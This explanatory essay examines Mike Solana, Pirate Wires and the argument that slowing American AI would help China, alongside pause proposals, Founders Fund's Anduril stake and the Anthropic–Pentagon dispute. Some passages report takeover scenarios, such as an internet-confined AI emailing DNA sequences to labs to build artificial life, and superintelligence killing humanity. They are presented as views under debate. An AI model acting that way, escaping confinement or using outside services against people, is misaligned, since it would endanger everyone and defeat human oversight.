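# Mike Solana and the argument that slowing American AI would help China

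## Who Mike Solana is and how the China argument works

Mike Solana is an American writer who comments on technology and politics. He is chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and the founder and editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, a media company that covers technology, politics and culture. In Pirate Wires he has attacked "doomers", a mocking name for people who think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity, and who often want its development slowed. Opponents of a slowdown commonly argue that if the United States slows its work on AI, China will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks of going fast. Advocates of this "race argument" use it against proposals as different as reporting duties for AI companies and a halt to all advanced development.

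Pirate Wires grew out of a podcast that Solana started in March 2020 and a newsletter that followed soon after. Founders Fund and Thiel funded the newsletter early on. Pirate Wires later hired several editors and now has more than 100,000 subscribers. Its *About Us* page describes a flagship edition with a regular letter from Solana and separate newsletters on the technology business, science and San Francisco politics. Christopher Beam, who profiled Solana for The Atlantic in October 2024, raised the possibility that Silicon Valley money has too much influence on the publication. Solana says the company is fully independent.

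Solana has a second audience through his job at Founders Fund. He runs the venture firm's podcast, its annual summit and Hereticon, described there as "a conference for thoughtcrime", according to the firm's staff page. The firm also invests in Anduril, which makes weapons and military software, so it has a financial stake in how the US government views rival countries.

Pirate Wires often criticizes familiar targets of the technology right. A passage from a 2024 Business Insider report, which Longreads reprinted, lists pieces against Anthony Fauci, diversity activists at Google and the head of NPR, and says Solana reserves his "fiercest ire" for San Francisco's liberal politicians. People well outside the technology right also read him. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, recommended Pirate Wires as a guide to how Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley think, and the magazine published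 an essay by Solana in 2025. Beam's profile, which RealClearBooks excerpted as *The Most Opinionated Man in America* (2024), reports that he called JD Vance "a great guy in the White House" shortly before Vance became vice president. In October 2025 the podcast Newcomer, in *Silicon Valley's Media War*, introduced him as a leading voice among technology's "heretics". These sources show that Solana gets attention, but not that any official changed a policy because of something he wrote.

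### The race argument in five steps

People usually state the race argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Written out, it has five steps:

1. AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. American limits on AI bind only Americans.
3. China will not slow down in response.
4. The American lead is small enough to lose.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of speed.

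The conclusion needs all five steps, and a critic can reject any one while accepting the rest. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. A one-in-three chance of Chinese dominance might still be reason enough to hurry, but confidence in one step, usually the last, does not establish the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the strongest claims that AI will decide who holds power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "will give a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian states could use it to conquer the world. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects this. In the Council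 on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he described the story he hears in Washington, in which the first country to build AI as able as an average person has it improve itself and soon owns a machine that rules the world. He objected that intelligence alone does not produce knowledge, because a system also needs data, tools and experiments, which take time.

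He added that most of China's effort goes elsewhere. He said the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to put good-enough AI into 70 percent of industry within four or five years and 90 percent within nine or ten. If national power comes from that kind of adoption, having the best model a few months earlier makes little difference. AI may still be important to national power, but there may be no point at which one country has won.

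The claim that American limits bind only Americans is nearly self-evident as a matter of law, since Congress cannot order a laboratory in Hangzhou to stop training a model. But the effects may spill over in practice. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), observed that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other, or that the other country steals them. If so, an American pause would leave Chinese developers who learn from American models with less to learn from, and would slow them down somewhat. Export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, are another exception, because they are American rules whose purpose is to hold back developers in China.

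Graylin says that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or even Europe. Developers there must have their models certified before release, and he says the country's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 of them. China also has rules on labeling AI-made content and on the origin of training data, and it holds laboratories liable for harm. These rules are good evidence that China does regulate AI, but weaker evidence that it would voluntarily stop or delay its most advanced work. Some of the checks concern political messaging, and Graylin himself says the rules have not slowed Chinese companies much. Alexander argues more tentatively that China has its own debate about safety and that American caution might strengthen the cautious side there, though nobody has tested whether it would.

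Whether a delay would end the American lead depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay. Graylin puts the lead at a few months, and Alexander puts it at one to two years. The length of the delay depends entirely on the policy, so a race argument that doesn't name a policy is incomplete.

The two camps disagree most about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of moving fast. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of superintelligence, argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that superintelligence could destroy all humans within our lifetimes. On his view, it hardly matters which country builds it. Someone who thinks this danger is imaginary will consider almost any Chinese lead worse. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which facts about China cannot settle.

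### Three policies the argument treats as one

"Slowing down" can mean a unilateral pause, in which one country halts advanced AI development whatever others do. It can also mean a mutual pause, in which rival countries halt too, under a treaty with checks on compliance. Or it can mean safety rules, which let development continue but require tests, disclosure or incident reports.

Simple arithmetic shows how differently the race argument applies to them. If L is the American lead, d is the delay a policy causes in the United States, and c is the delay it causes in China, all in months, then the lead afterwards is L − d + c. Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 12.

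| Policy | American delay (d) | Chinese delay (c) | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause of 18 months | 18 | 0 | −6 (China leads) |
| The same pause, if Chinese developers slow by half as much for lack of models to learn from | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Mutual pause of 18 months | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Safety rules that cost half a month | 0.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

The race argument is strongest against a unilateral pause. If American limits bind only Americans and China does not respond, c is zero, and any pause longer than the American lead puts China ahead. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, even a shorter pause does harm, because he thinks every month of lead matters and a tight race is the most dangerous kind.

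The same reasoning does not work against a mutual pause, because the treaty is meant to make c equal to d. An opponent would also have to argue that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. Either may well be true, but evidence that China would not slow down if America did so alone is not automatically evidence that it would not keep an agreement for both to slow down. A secret Chinese program would bring c back toward zero while American laboratories sat idle, so the treaty would depend on inspection. Alexander discusses a proposal to tag advanced chips so that governments can track where the chips are and what they are being used for. The tags would help police a treaty, and in the meantime they would make it harder to smuggle American chips into China.

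This matters because few people seem to be asking for a unilateral pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Alexander, who sympathizes with the safety movement, quotes Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme campaign group of its kind: "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty."

For safety rules, the argument depends on how large d is. The two most discussed American measures of 2025 were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As Alexander summarizes them, they focus on having the largest developers publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. The companies would also test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, tell the government if it can, and not punish whistleblowers. None of these requirements stops a company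 from training its next model. But if every new model came out half a month later than it otherwise would, and the delays accumulated, the imaginary 12-month lead would be gone after 24 models. Someone who opposes safety rules because of the race with China has to argue that the actual delay per model is much longer than half a month, or that these rules will lead to stricter ones.

### Andreessen, Vance and Sacks

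People other than Solana have stated the race argument most clearly. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a long essay against AI regulation on his firm's site, a16z. Near the end he wrote, "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He said that China's Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling the country's population and intends to spread that model abroad through its telephone networks, its foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. He argued that the West should adopt AI throughout its economy as fast as it can, and likened this strategy to Ronald Reagan's in the Cold War.

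The comparison of dangers is easy for Andreessen because earlier in the essay he dismisses the fears that AI will kill people, ruin society, end employment or cause crippling inequality. He accepts only one familiar danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He also says that banning AI to keep it from criminals and hostile states would take something like a world government in control of every computer, which also works as an objection to a mutual pause. A month later he described how the subject of China helped him in Washington, where his conversations with policymakers "go very differently" once it comes up, Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (2023).

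Vice President JD Vance was less certain than Andreessen, whose essay expresses no doubt. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), a New York Times interview released on May 21, Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said part of the trouble was the arms race, and asked, "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", leaving Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. He had just listed other dangers he takes seriously, including the collapse of cybersecurity and teenagers who prefer chatbots to people. A verified mutual pause would answer his worry about China, though he did not mention one.

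David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, used the argument against regulation in general. He left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Reuters. At Davos on January 21, 2026, he said that if the states had 1,200 different AI laws "clamping down on innovation, I worry that we could lose the AI race", as Bove reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026). He called the doomer outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and counted Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers as part of the country's "fit of pessimism". His evidence was a survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. Public attitudes are little evidence of whether any particular law would slow an American laboratory,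 and his figure of 1,200 doesn't separate laws that require companies to report dangerous test results from, for example, rules about hiring software.

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also make this argument. Graylin said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead AI development at Google and Anthropic, had said in an interview that they would like to slow down but couldn't because China wouldn't.

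Solana made none of these statements, and having the same opponents as Andreessen or Sacks does not commit him to their reasoning. In his 2023 essays on AI, he ridicules the people who wanted a pause but does not state the China claim outright.

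## Solana on the 2023 calls to pause AI, and what he has said since

In the spring of 2023, two proposals to halt AI development drew wide attention. An open letter in March asked for a six-month pause. Elon Musk signed it, and the list also contained several fake signatures, at times including those of Sam Altman, Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI will kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little, so he wrote an essay for TIME instead of signing.

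In early April, Solana attacked both in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He dismissed the letter in a few lines and spent most of the piece on Yudkowsky, whose program he summarized in three demands. Every country would stop large new training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would also shut down all large clusters of AI chips. Finally, they would track chip sales and bomb any country that tried to build a new cluster, even one with nuclear weapons.

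Solana paraphrases the last demand more bluntly than Yudkowsky put it in the TIME sentences Solana quotes, which say governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". But the paraphrase is fair on the main point. Yudkowsky did write that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange.

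The race argument applies differently to the two proposals. If only American laboratories had observed the letter's six-month pause, China would have gained at most six months on them, which falls between the low and high estimates of the American lead. Yudkowsky's halt would cover every country, China included, by force if necessary.

### The argument of "Bomb the Data Centers"

Solana first argues that the belief that AI is about to kill everyone has become an "intelligence signal" in the technology industry. Because AI represents intelligence, he says, fearing it in public is a safe way to show off special insight into the subject. He thinks this also explains why so many industry leaders didn't object to the talk of airstrikes. They have reputations as thoughtful people, and objecting might make them seem not to understand how powerful AI is.

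Solana had made a similar argument in a 2018 essay that he later republished, writing, "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear people who fear artificial intelligence." He compared superintelligence to an inkblot test. Nobody can know what such a mind would want, he argued, so people imagine their own minds with unlimited power, and those who see a monster are afraid of something like themselves.

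Both essays explain why someone might hold a belief, which leaves open whether the belief is true. A doctor who warns about smoking to look clever is still right about smoking. But if engineers say they are afraid because it is fashionable, as the signaling theory holds, then the number who say so or sign an open letter is weak evidence of danger. The inkblot comparison also counts against optimists, because someone who can't know what a superintelligence would want can't know that it would be kind. By 2023 Solana seems to accept this, since he agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict.

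He then questions whether the doomers believe their own warnings. He says he never really believed most people who call abortion murder, because if a factory down the street were killing newborns, they would do much more than protest. He similarly doubts people who warn about global warming and then buy waterfront property on Martha's Vineyard. He observes that Yudkowsky mostly goes on podcasts. Solana concedes that moderate behavior doesn't make moderates right, but he thinks the gap between the doomers' words and actions casts doubt on most of what they propose.

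This is the weakest part of the essay. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone still has good reasons not to attack engineers. Attacks would be wrong, and they would fail because engineers at other companies would carry on. Yudkowsky's plan relies on governments, which could in principle stop all the laboratories at once. Solana doesn't look at what people give up for the belief, such as well-paid jobs at AI companies, which would be a better test of sincerity. His argument also fits awkwardly with his closing warning to Yudkowsky, "You're going to get someone killed." He can hold both views only if most of Yudkowsky's followers are insincere and a few unstable ones take him literally. That may well be true, and it is a reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

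Solana compares AI with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a single atomic blast might ignite the atmosphere. By Solana's account, Arthur Compton, another physicist on the bomb project, argued that even a minuscule chance of this was reason enough to stop. The work went on, and as Solana puts it, "Now we have nuclear power." He admits this is only one anecdote, but says people who predict an imminent AI apocalypse don't have even one.

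If Teller had been right, nobody would be alive to tell the story, so every anecdote of this kind has a happy ending. The physicists could also calculate whether the air would burn before they exploded anything, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence. Their research is also an odd example of a case where the worriers should have relaxed, because it produced nuclear weapons, which are the reason Solana finds Yudkowsky's plan so frightening.

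Solana's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI confined to the internet could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins on demand, and so begin building artificial life. Solana calls this "magic, basically". He describes existing AI as a very powerful mirror, trained on human language, that can do most legal work, and he is glad that more people will be able to afford a lawyer. He says he would change his mind if he saw real evidence.

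The two men disagree most about whether to act before there is clear evidence of danger. If the first unmistakable sign is the disaster itself, waiting for it is fatal. But if no evidence is required, anyone who can describe a vivid enough catastrophe can justify bombing. Partial evidence, such as tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, could reduce the disagreement. Solana asks for proof of an "actual, impending, literal apocalypse" and doesn't say whether anything less would persuade him.

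Solana's objection to risking nuclear war doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He asks whether a country should be willing to bomb a nuclear superpower to prevent a speculative disaster, and his "cautious sense" is no. He says the only violence in the story that isn't speculative is the violence Yudkowsky proposes. That is slightly unfair, because the airstrikes would happen only if a country defied the ban.

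A simple calculation, which neither man makes, suggests that Solana and Yudkowsky disagree over airstrikes mostly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that enforcing a halt lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by x, and adds a chance y of a nuclear war that would kill a fraction f of humanity. If only the deaths of people now alive count, enforcement saves lives on average when x > y × f. With invented numbers, cutting the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points would outweigh a 2 percent chance of a war that killed half of humanity, because 2 percent times one half is only 1 percent. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain without a halt, so for him x is very large and he can accept a large y. Solana sees no evidence of the danger, so for him x is close to zero and even a small y is far too high.

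Solana doesn't name the nuclear superpower in his question, though China would be an obvious candidate. Even if he means China, his point is about its weapons, not its AI. He says trying to stop a rival by force would be too dangerous, while advocates of the race argument say the same about letting China get ahead.

China appears in the same issue of the newsletter, below the essay, in a list of links that also covers TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. One link is to news about the incoming chairwoman of Huawei. Another is to a remark by the chair of the House select committee on China, who said that China views AI as a weapon for perfecting its surveillance state. Solana doesn't comment on the remark or connect it with the pause. He made his case without the race argument and may not have needed it, because someone who sees no apocalypse coming has no reason to pause, whatever China does.

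### His own worries about AI

Solana does not share Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI. In *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, he expected AI to take over much office and creative work, with unpredictable consequences for culture and politics, but he predicted neither a robot heaven nor a robot hell. He also complained that "techno optimists" had failed to describe a future that anyone would want.

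His main fear there is about who will be in control. "AI is a centralizing technology," he writes, because powerful language models are extremely expensive and a handful of people control them. In one of his examples, robot lawyers could give everyone good representation at almost no cost, but somebody has to choose which interpretations of the law they learn from, and there is no neutral choice between the judicial philosophies of Antonin Scalia and Ketanji Brown Jackson. He expects the same hidden choices in AI teachers, AI doctors and the systems that moderate social media, which would look impartial while their programmers ruled. The alignment he cares about is between the values of the people who control the machines and those of everyone else.

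This fear complicates Andreessen's warning about AI in the hands of China's Communist Party. In *Chaos*, the technology's own programmers hold hidden power over what others read and learn, and an American victory over China would not remove them. Many people would still prefer American programmers to the Communist Party, but the choice is less comfortable than Andreessen makes it sound.

Solana took up the subject again on April 17, 2023, in a short introduction to "Against Safetyism", a guest essay in Pirate Wires (Hobart and Huber, 2023). Byrne Hobart, who writes a newsletter on finance and technology, and Tobias Huber, a writer and company founder, wrote the essay. Critics use the word "safetyism" for treating the avoidance of risk as the highest value. In his introduction, Solana says he hopes he has made clear that he is "not a blind accelerationist", that AI's potential is unpredictable,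 and that concern about it is generally justified. He also says that safetyism is "perhaps" more dangerous than any of the existential worries about AI.

Solana doesn't explain why safetyism is so dangerous. He could mean that it helps China, as an advocate of the race argument would say, or that excessive caution stops useful inventions. His guests were about to publish a book on technological stagnation, which makes the second reading a little more likely. In the same introduction he rejects "firebombing" data centers, which sounds like a crime by private fanatics. Yudkowsky's proposal was also frightening, but it was for airstrikes by governments.

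In "Bomb the Data Centers," Solana also asks the people building AI to be much more transparent about their goals and long-term strategy, though he suspects that they don't have much of either. He says that the broad doomer criticism, that it is dangerous and stupid to build something nobody can understand, "resonates" with him. AI companies could provide the transparency he wants voluntarily, and he doesn't say that a law should require it. But his request overlaps with the safety rules that states later debated, several of which are about disclosure.

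In an interview on May 1, 2025, Solana raised a different worry. According to TBPN Digest's automated summary, *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), he described watching a model confirm the delusions of grandeur of a user who seemed to be mentally ill. The summary calls this his "first genuine moment of concern" about AI risk. That seems to conflict with his statement in April 2023 that AI carries a great deal of risk, so the description may be exaggerated. He also said that most predictions about AI are noise because forecasters gain by making strong claims. That complaint applies to forecasts of Chinese dominance as much as to forecasts of extinction.

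### What Solana has said about China

Solana comes closest to the China claim in "Golden Age," an essay about Disney World, building new cities and cutting red tape. He discussed it with the writer Packy McCormick on Not Boring's *Hyperlegible 008*. They compared America's "building paralysis" with China's ability to build and talked about special zones with fewer regulations, with rare earth metals and chips among the things at stake.

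This shares with the race argument the idea that American rules stop Americans from doing what China goes ahead and does. AI also needs chips, but the subject here is factories and cities, where delays usually come from permits and local objections. It is reasonable to guess that Solana would oppose rules that slowed data center construction. It is much harder to guess whether he thinks a test for dangerous capabilities would make the United States lose its lead.

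Searches of his essays, podcasts and posts up to December 2026 found no statement by him that slowing American AI would hand the lead to China, or that safety advocates are naive about geopolitics. They also did not find the text of "the grey pill", a Pirate Wires newsletter. The description of *#1173 Mike Solana*, an undated podcast interview with the title question "Will A.I. Destroy The World?", lists Covid, crime and AI among the topics but not China. Solana talks and posts a great deal, so he may have made the argument somewhere, but the available evidence better supports calling him an opponent of doomers than an advocate of the race argument.

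In August 2026, Solana posted about a related subject, the opposition to data centers. Around the same time, X said it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centers in the United States, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X said only that the posts "could manipulate" what it called a legitimate debate. If the Chinese government was behind them, someone there presumably thinks that fewer American data centers would be good for China, which gives the race argument some support where computing power is concerned. But the number of accounts doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, and Americans who worry about their electricity supply already had that worry. The timing also doesn't show that Solana blames China for the opposition.

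### Are pause advocates naive about China?

The best-known supporters of a pause do take China into account, though critics often say they have forgotten about it. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium is worldwide, and the airstrikes he proposes make sense only as a response to a country that refuses to stop. Nate Soares said on the Carnegie Endowment podcast that he wants the United States, China and other countries to stop superintelligence together. Pause AI wants a treaty that China also signs. Solana's complaint is that Yudkowsky is far too ready to use force against a country that won't cooperate, which is almost the opposite of calling him naive.

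It is easier to accuse pause advocates of expecting too much of a treaty. In the answer that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Pause AI says China should also want a treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop and has sufficient means of enforcement. This is a guess about how the Chinese government sees its interests, and it depends mostly on the condition about enforcement. Graylin, who is at least as confident, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the belief that China won't slow down if America does is "complete BS", but that doesn't settle whether Beijing would sign a treaty.

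Some people in the safety movement underestimated how good Chinese AI would become. A contributor to LessWrong, the online forum of the "rationalist" community around Yudkowsky, collected their mistakes in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*. Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of slowing AI, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another forum member had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The contributor asked how many people had supported a pause because they believed that only Western laboratories mattered, and complained that few had admitted the error after Chinese companies such as DeepSeek released strong models for anyone to download.

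Leahy replied that only American companies were driving the race when he made the remark, and that others had joined it in the two years since. He said he had changed his views, and compared his critic to someone who mocks a man for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. The comparison works if Leahy was only describing the present, but less well if he meant that the West could stop without worrying about anyone else, because others may catch up during a pause.

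Other commenters defended the old predictions. One said that China still lacked computing power, that its government still valued stability and control, and that everyone had expected it to follow closely behind American companies. Another argued that DeepSeek's models had not advanced the frontier of what AI can do, and that a company's success doesn't show that a government is racing toward general AI. Asked what would change his mind, he suggested a dramatic step, such as the state gathering large amounts of computing power into a national project. The person who asked thought this set the bar too high, since by some measures China had already caught up, whatever its government intended.

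The most useful reply separated two claims that the original post had combined. Events had shown that some people were wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter. But the claim that a Western slowdown is pointless because China won't follow was the contributor's own theory. China could have a strong AI industry whether or not its government would sign a treaty.

The post collects quotations chosen to make a point, so it can't show how common the mistake was. The mistake still matters, because anyone who supported a pause believing that China was far behind now has to get China's agreement or accept that China may go ahead.

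## Founders Fund, Anduril and the question of interest

Solana may not use the race argument, but his employer could make money from it. Founders Fund has put at least $2.6 billion into Anduril, which sells weapons to the US military, and has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of the technology industry say companies talk about a race with China because doing so wins them contracts and keeps regulators away.

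### What Anduril makes and who pays for it

Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens and three others founded Anduril in 2017. Luckey and Stephens had met three years earlier at a Founders Fund retreat in British Columbia, according to Contrary Research. Luckey, then 22, had just sold his virtual reality company, Oculus, to Facebook for $2.3 billion. Stephens is now Anduril's executive chairman and a general partner at Founders Fund, one of Anduril's main investors.

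Anduril's products include drones, missile engines, radar systems and undersea sensors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). They use AI mainly through Lattice, the software that connects them. According to Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*, Lattice collects data from radar, cameras and other sensors, analyzes it to help people make decisions, and in some cases acts on its own under human supervision.

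Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* reports that Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, Fury, flew a full mission without direct human intervention in October 2025, and that an Anduril executive said someone only had to push a button. In a separate demonstration in West Texas, one person gave fairly simple directions to several aircraft at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* discloses that Anduril paid for journalists to travel there. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence of how its software would perform against an enemy.

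The software that flies a jet this way is different from the frontier models that pause advocates worry about. Anduril could probably keep selling most of its current products under a ban on training larger language models. Anduril gains from the rivalry with China mainly because a government that fears a war buys more weapons.

Founders Fund has invested in every Anduril funding round, according to The Information's *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*. In June 2025, the firm wrote its largest check ever, for $1 billion, according to Mathews's *With massive funding round and $31 billion valuation* (2025). The table adds two older rounds from Komo's company directory, *How much has Anduril raised?*, and the latest valuation from Dina's *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (2026).

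| Date | Transaction | Anduril's valuation | Founders Fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First funding | Undisclosed | Early backer |
| 2024 | $1.5 billion round | $14 billion | Led it with Sands Capital |
| June 2025 | $2.5 billion round | $30.5 billion | Led it with $1 billion |
| May 2026 | $5 billion round | $61 billion | About $624 million |
| October 2026 | Offer to buy up to $1.3 billion of employees' shares | About $90 billion | None reported |

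If the share price rose in line with the valuation, the $624 million that Founders Fund invested in May was worth about $920 million by October. Thiel and other managers and employees used their own money to supply $1.5 billion of a $6 billion fund for later-stage companies that the firm raised in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026). Solana may or may not be among them.

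Anduril depends heavily on the government. *Anduril wins $65m US Army contract to build TITAN hardware* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army ordered $65 million of hardware for its TITAN program in September 2026. In October Anduril announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, more than the $2.2 billion the company took in during 2025. China is not the only reason for its growth. *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) linked investors' enthusiasm to the American conflict with Iran.

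### Thiel on Google, and Luckey on the Pentagon

Peter Thiel was worried about Chinese AI four years before the calls for a pause. In a July 2019 speech and a New York Times essay soon afterwards, *Good for Google, Bad for America*, he attacked Google for running an AI laboratory in China while giving up an AI contract with the Pentagon. The contract was for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and thousands of Google employees had protested against it. Thiel saw AI as a military technology and thought Google was helping China's military. Google denied working with the Chinese military.

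Thiel complained that Google was speeding China up. Someone could agree with him and still want strict safety rules at home, so his complaint fits better with the case for export controls than with the case against slowing American AI. Thiel also had interests of his own, since he had co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the military, and sat on the board of Facebook, one of Google's main competitors.

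Luckey evidently takes the Chinese threat seriously too. In September 2026 he gave the keynote at a defense forum in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. But when he spoke about military AI earlier that year, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, he focused on who should set its limits.

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for anything lawful. After the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on March 5, 2026, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). The government normally uses this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and the label could force other military contractors to stop using Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's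 chief executive, said the company saw no choice but to challenge the decision in court.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, gave his side to Pirate Wires that March. He said he had found 25 pages of terms listing things he couldn't do, including using Claude to plan strikes. He said he asked Anthropic what would happen if hypersonic missiles were 90 seconds away and only a machine could react in time, and the company answered that he could call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic has called this account "patently false". The company says its technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and the law hasn't caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

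Luckey sided with the Pentagon and said he would have reacted even more forcefully, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). He argued that if every supplier set its own conditions, the military would have to check each operation against five companies' rules. In another interview, described in Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026), he said such decisions should be "in the hands of the people", meaning the government they elect. Otherwise, he said, executives would have more power over foreign policy than the president.

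Luckey's principle doesn't support the race argument, because it would also require companies to obey if Congress passed safety rules or ordered a pause. Here, the government was punishing one of the country's leading AI developers. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the decision "a gift to our adversaries". Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that destroying Anthropic would not help the United States stay ahead of China. Someone who cared above all about the American lead would have preferred a milder response, such as letting the contract lapse and buying from OpenAI, which signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first threats against Anthropic.

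Luckey's position also suits Anduril, which sells to the Pentagon, though he could hold it sincerely. In October 2026 CNBC asked Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration. Schimpf answered, "We win based on the merits", Dina reported.

Searches found no statement by Stephens on the dispute or on deterring China, and working with Luckey doesn't prove that he agrees with him.

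The same caution applies to Solana. In February 2026, Pirate Wires cheered the news that the military had reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and mocked Anthropic's objections. It had published a feature on Anduril's Fury the day before. Another feature claims that the United States has fallen "dangerously behind china on drones", which is close to the race argument, though drones are not frontier models. As editor-in-chief, Solana is responsible for what the publication prints, but its articles don't necessarily express his own views. Searches found no statement by him endorsing Thiel's criticism of Google or Luckey's view of the dispute.

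In his 2023 essays, Solana worried about a handful of people controlling powerful AI. That worry could lead him to side with Luckey against executives who overrule elected governments, or with Anthropic against a government that uses AI to watch its citizens.

### Does the money explain the argument?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of the race argument in lobbying back to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

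Several of its examples concern regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI later mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used it to support requests as different as more data centers and looser copyright rules.

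Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI improved a great deal in those years, so the Pentagon might have asked for more money even without the lobbying.

In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

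Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies, each in line with the company's own interests. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

Transformer's history describes Thiel's connections to the administration but doesn't mention any lobbying by Founders Fund or Anduril. Vance once worked at another of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. This is good evidence that Thiel has access to people in power, but it doesn't show what he has asked them for.

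Even a complete record of lobbying would not show whether the race argument is true. Likewise, Solana's theory that engineers fear AI in order to look clever does not show whether their fears are justified. A speaker's motive does affect how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that slowing down would give China the lead. A neutral expert would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise the listener's estimate to 75 percent. A weapons investor might say it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false, so hearing it from the investor should raise the estimate only to about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a claim from an interested speaker is weak evidence for the claim rather than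 evidence against it.

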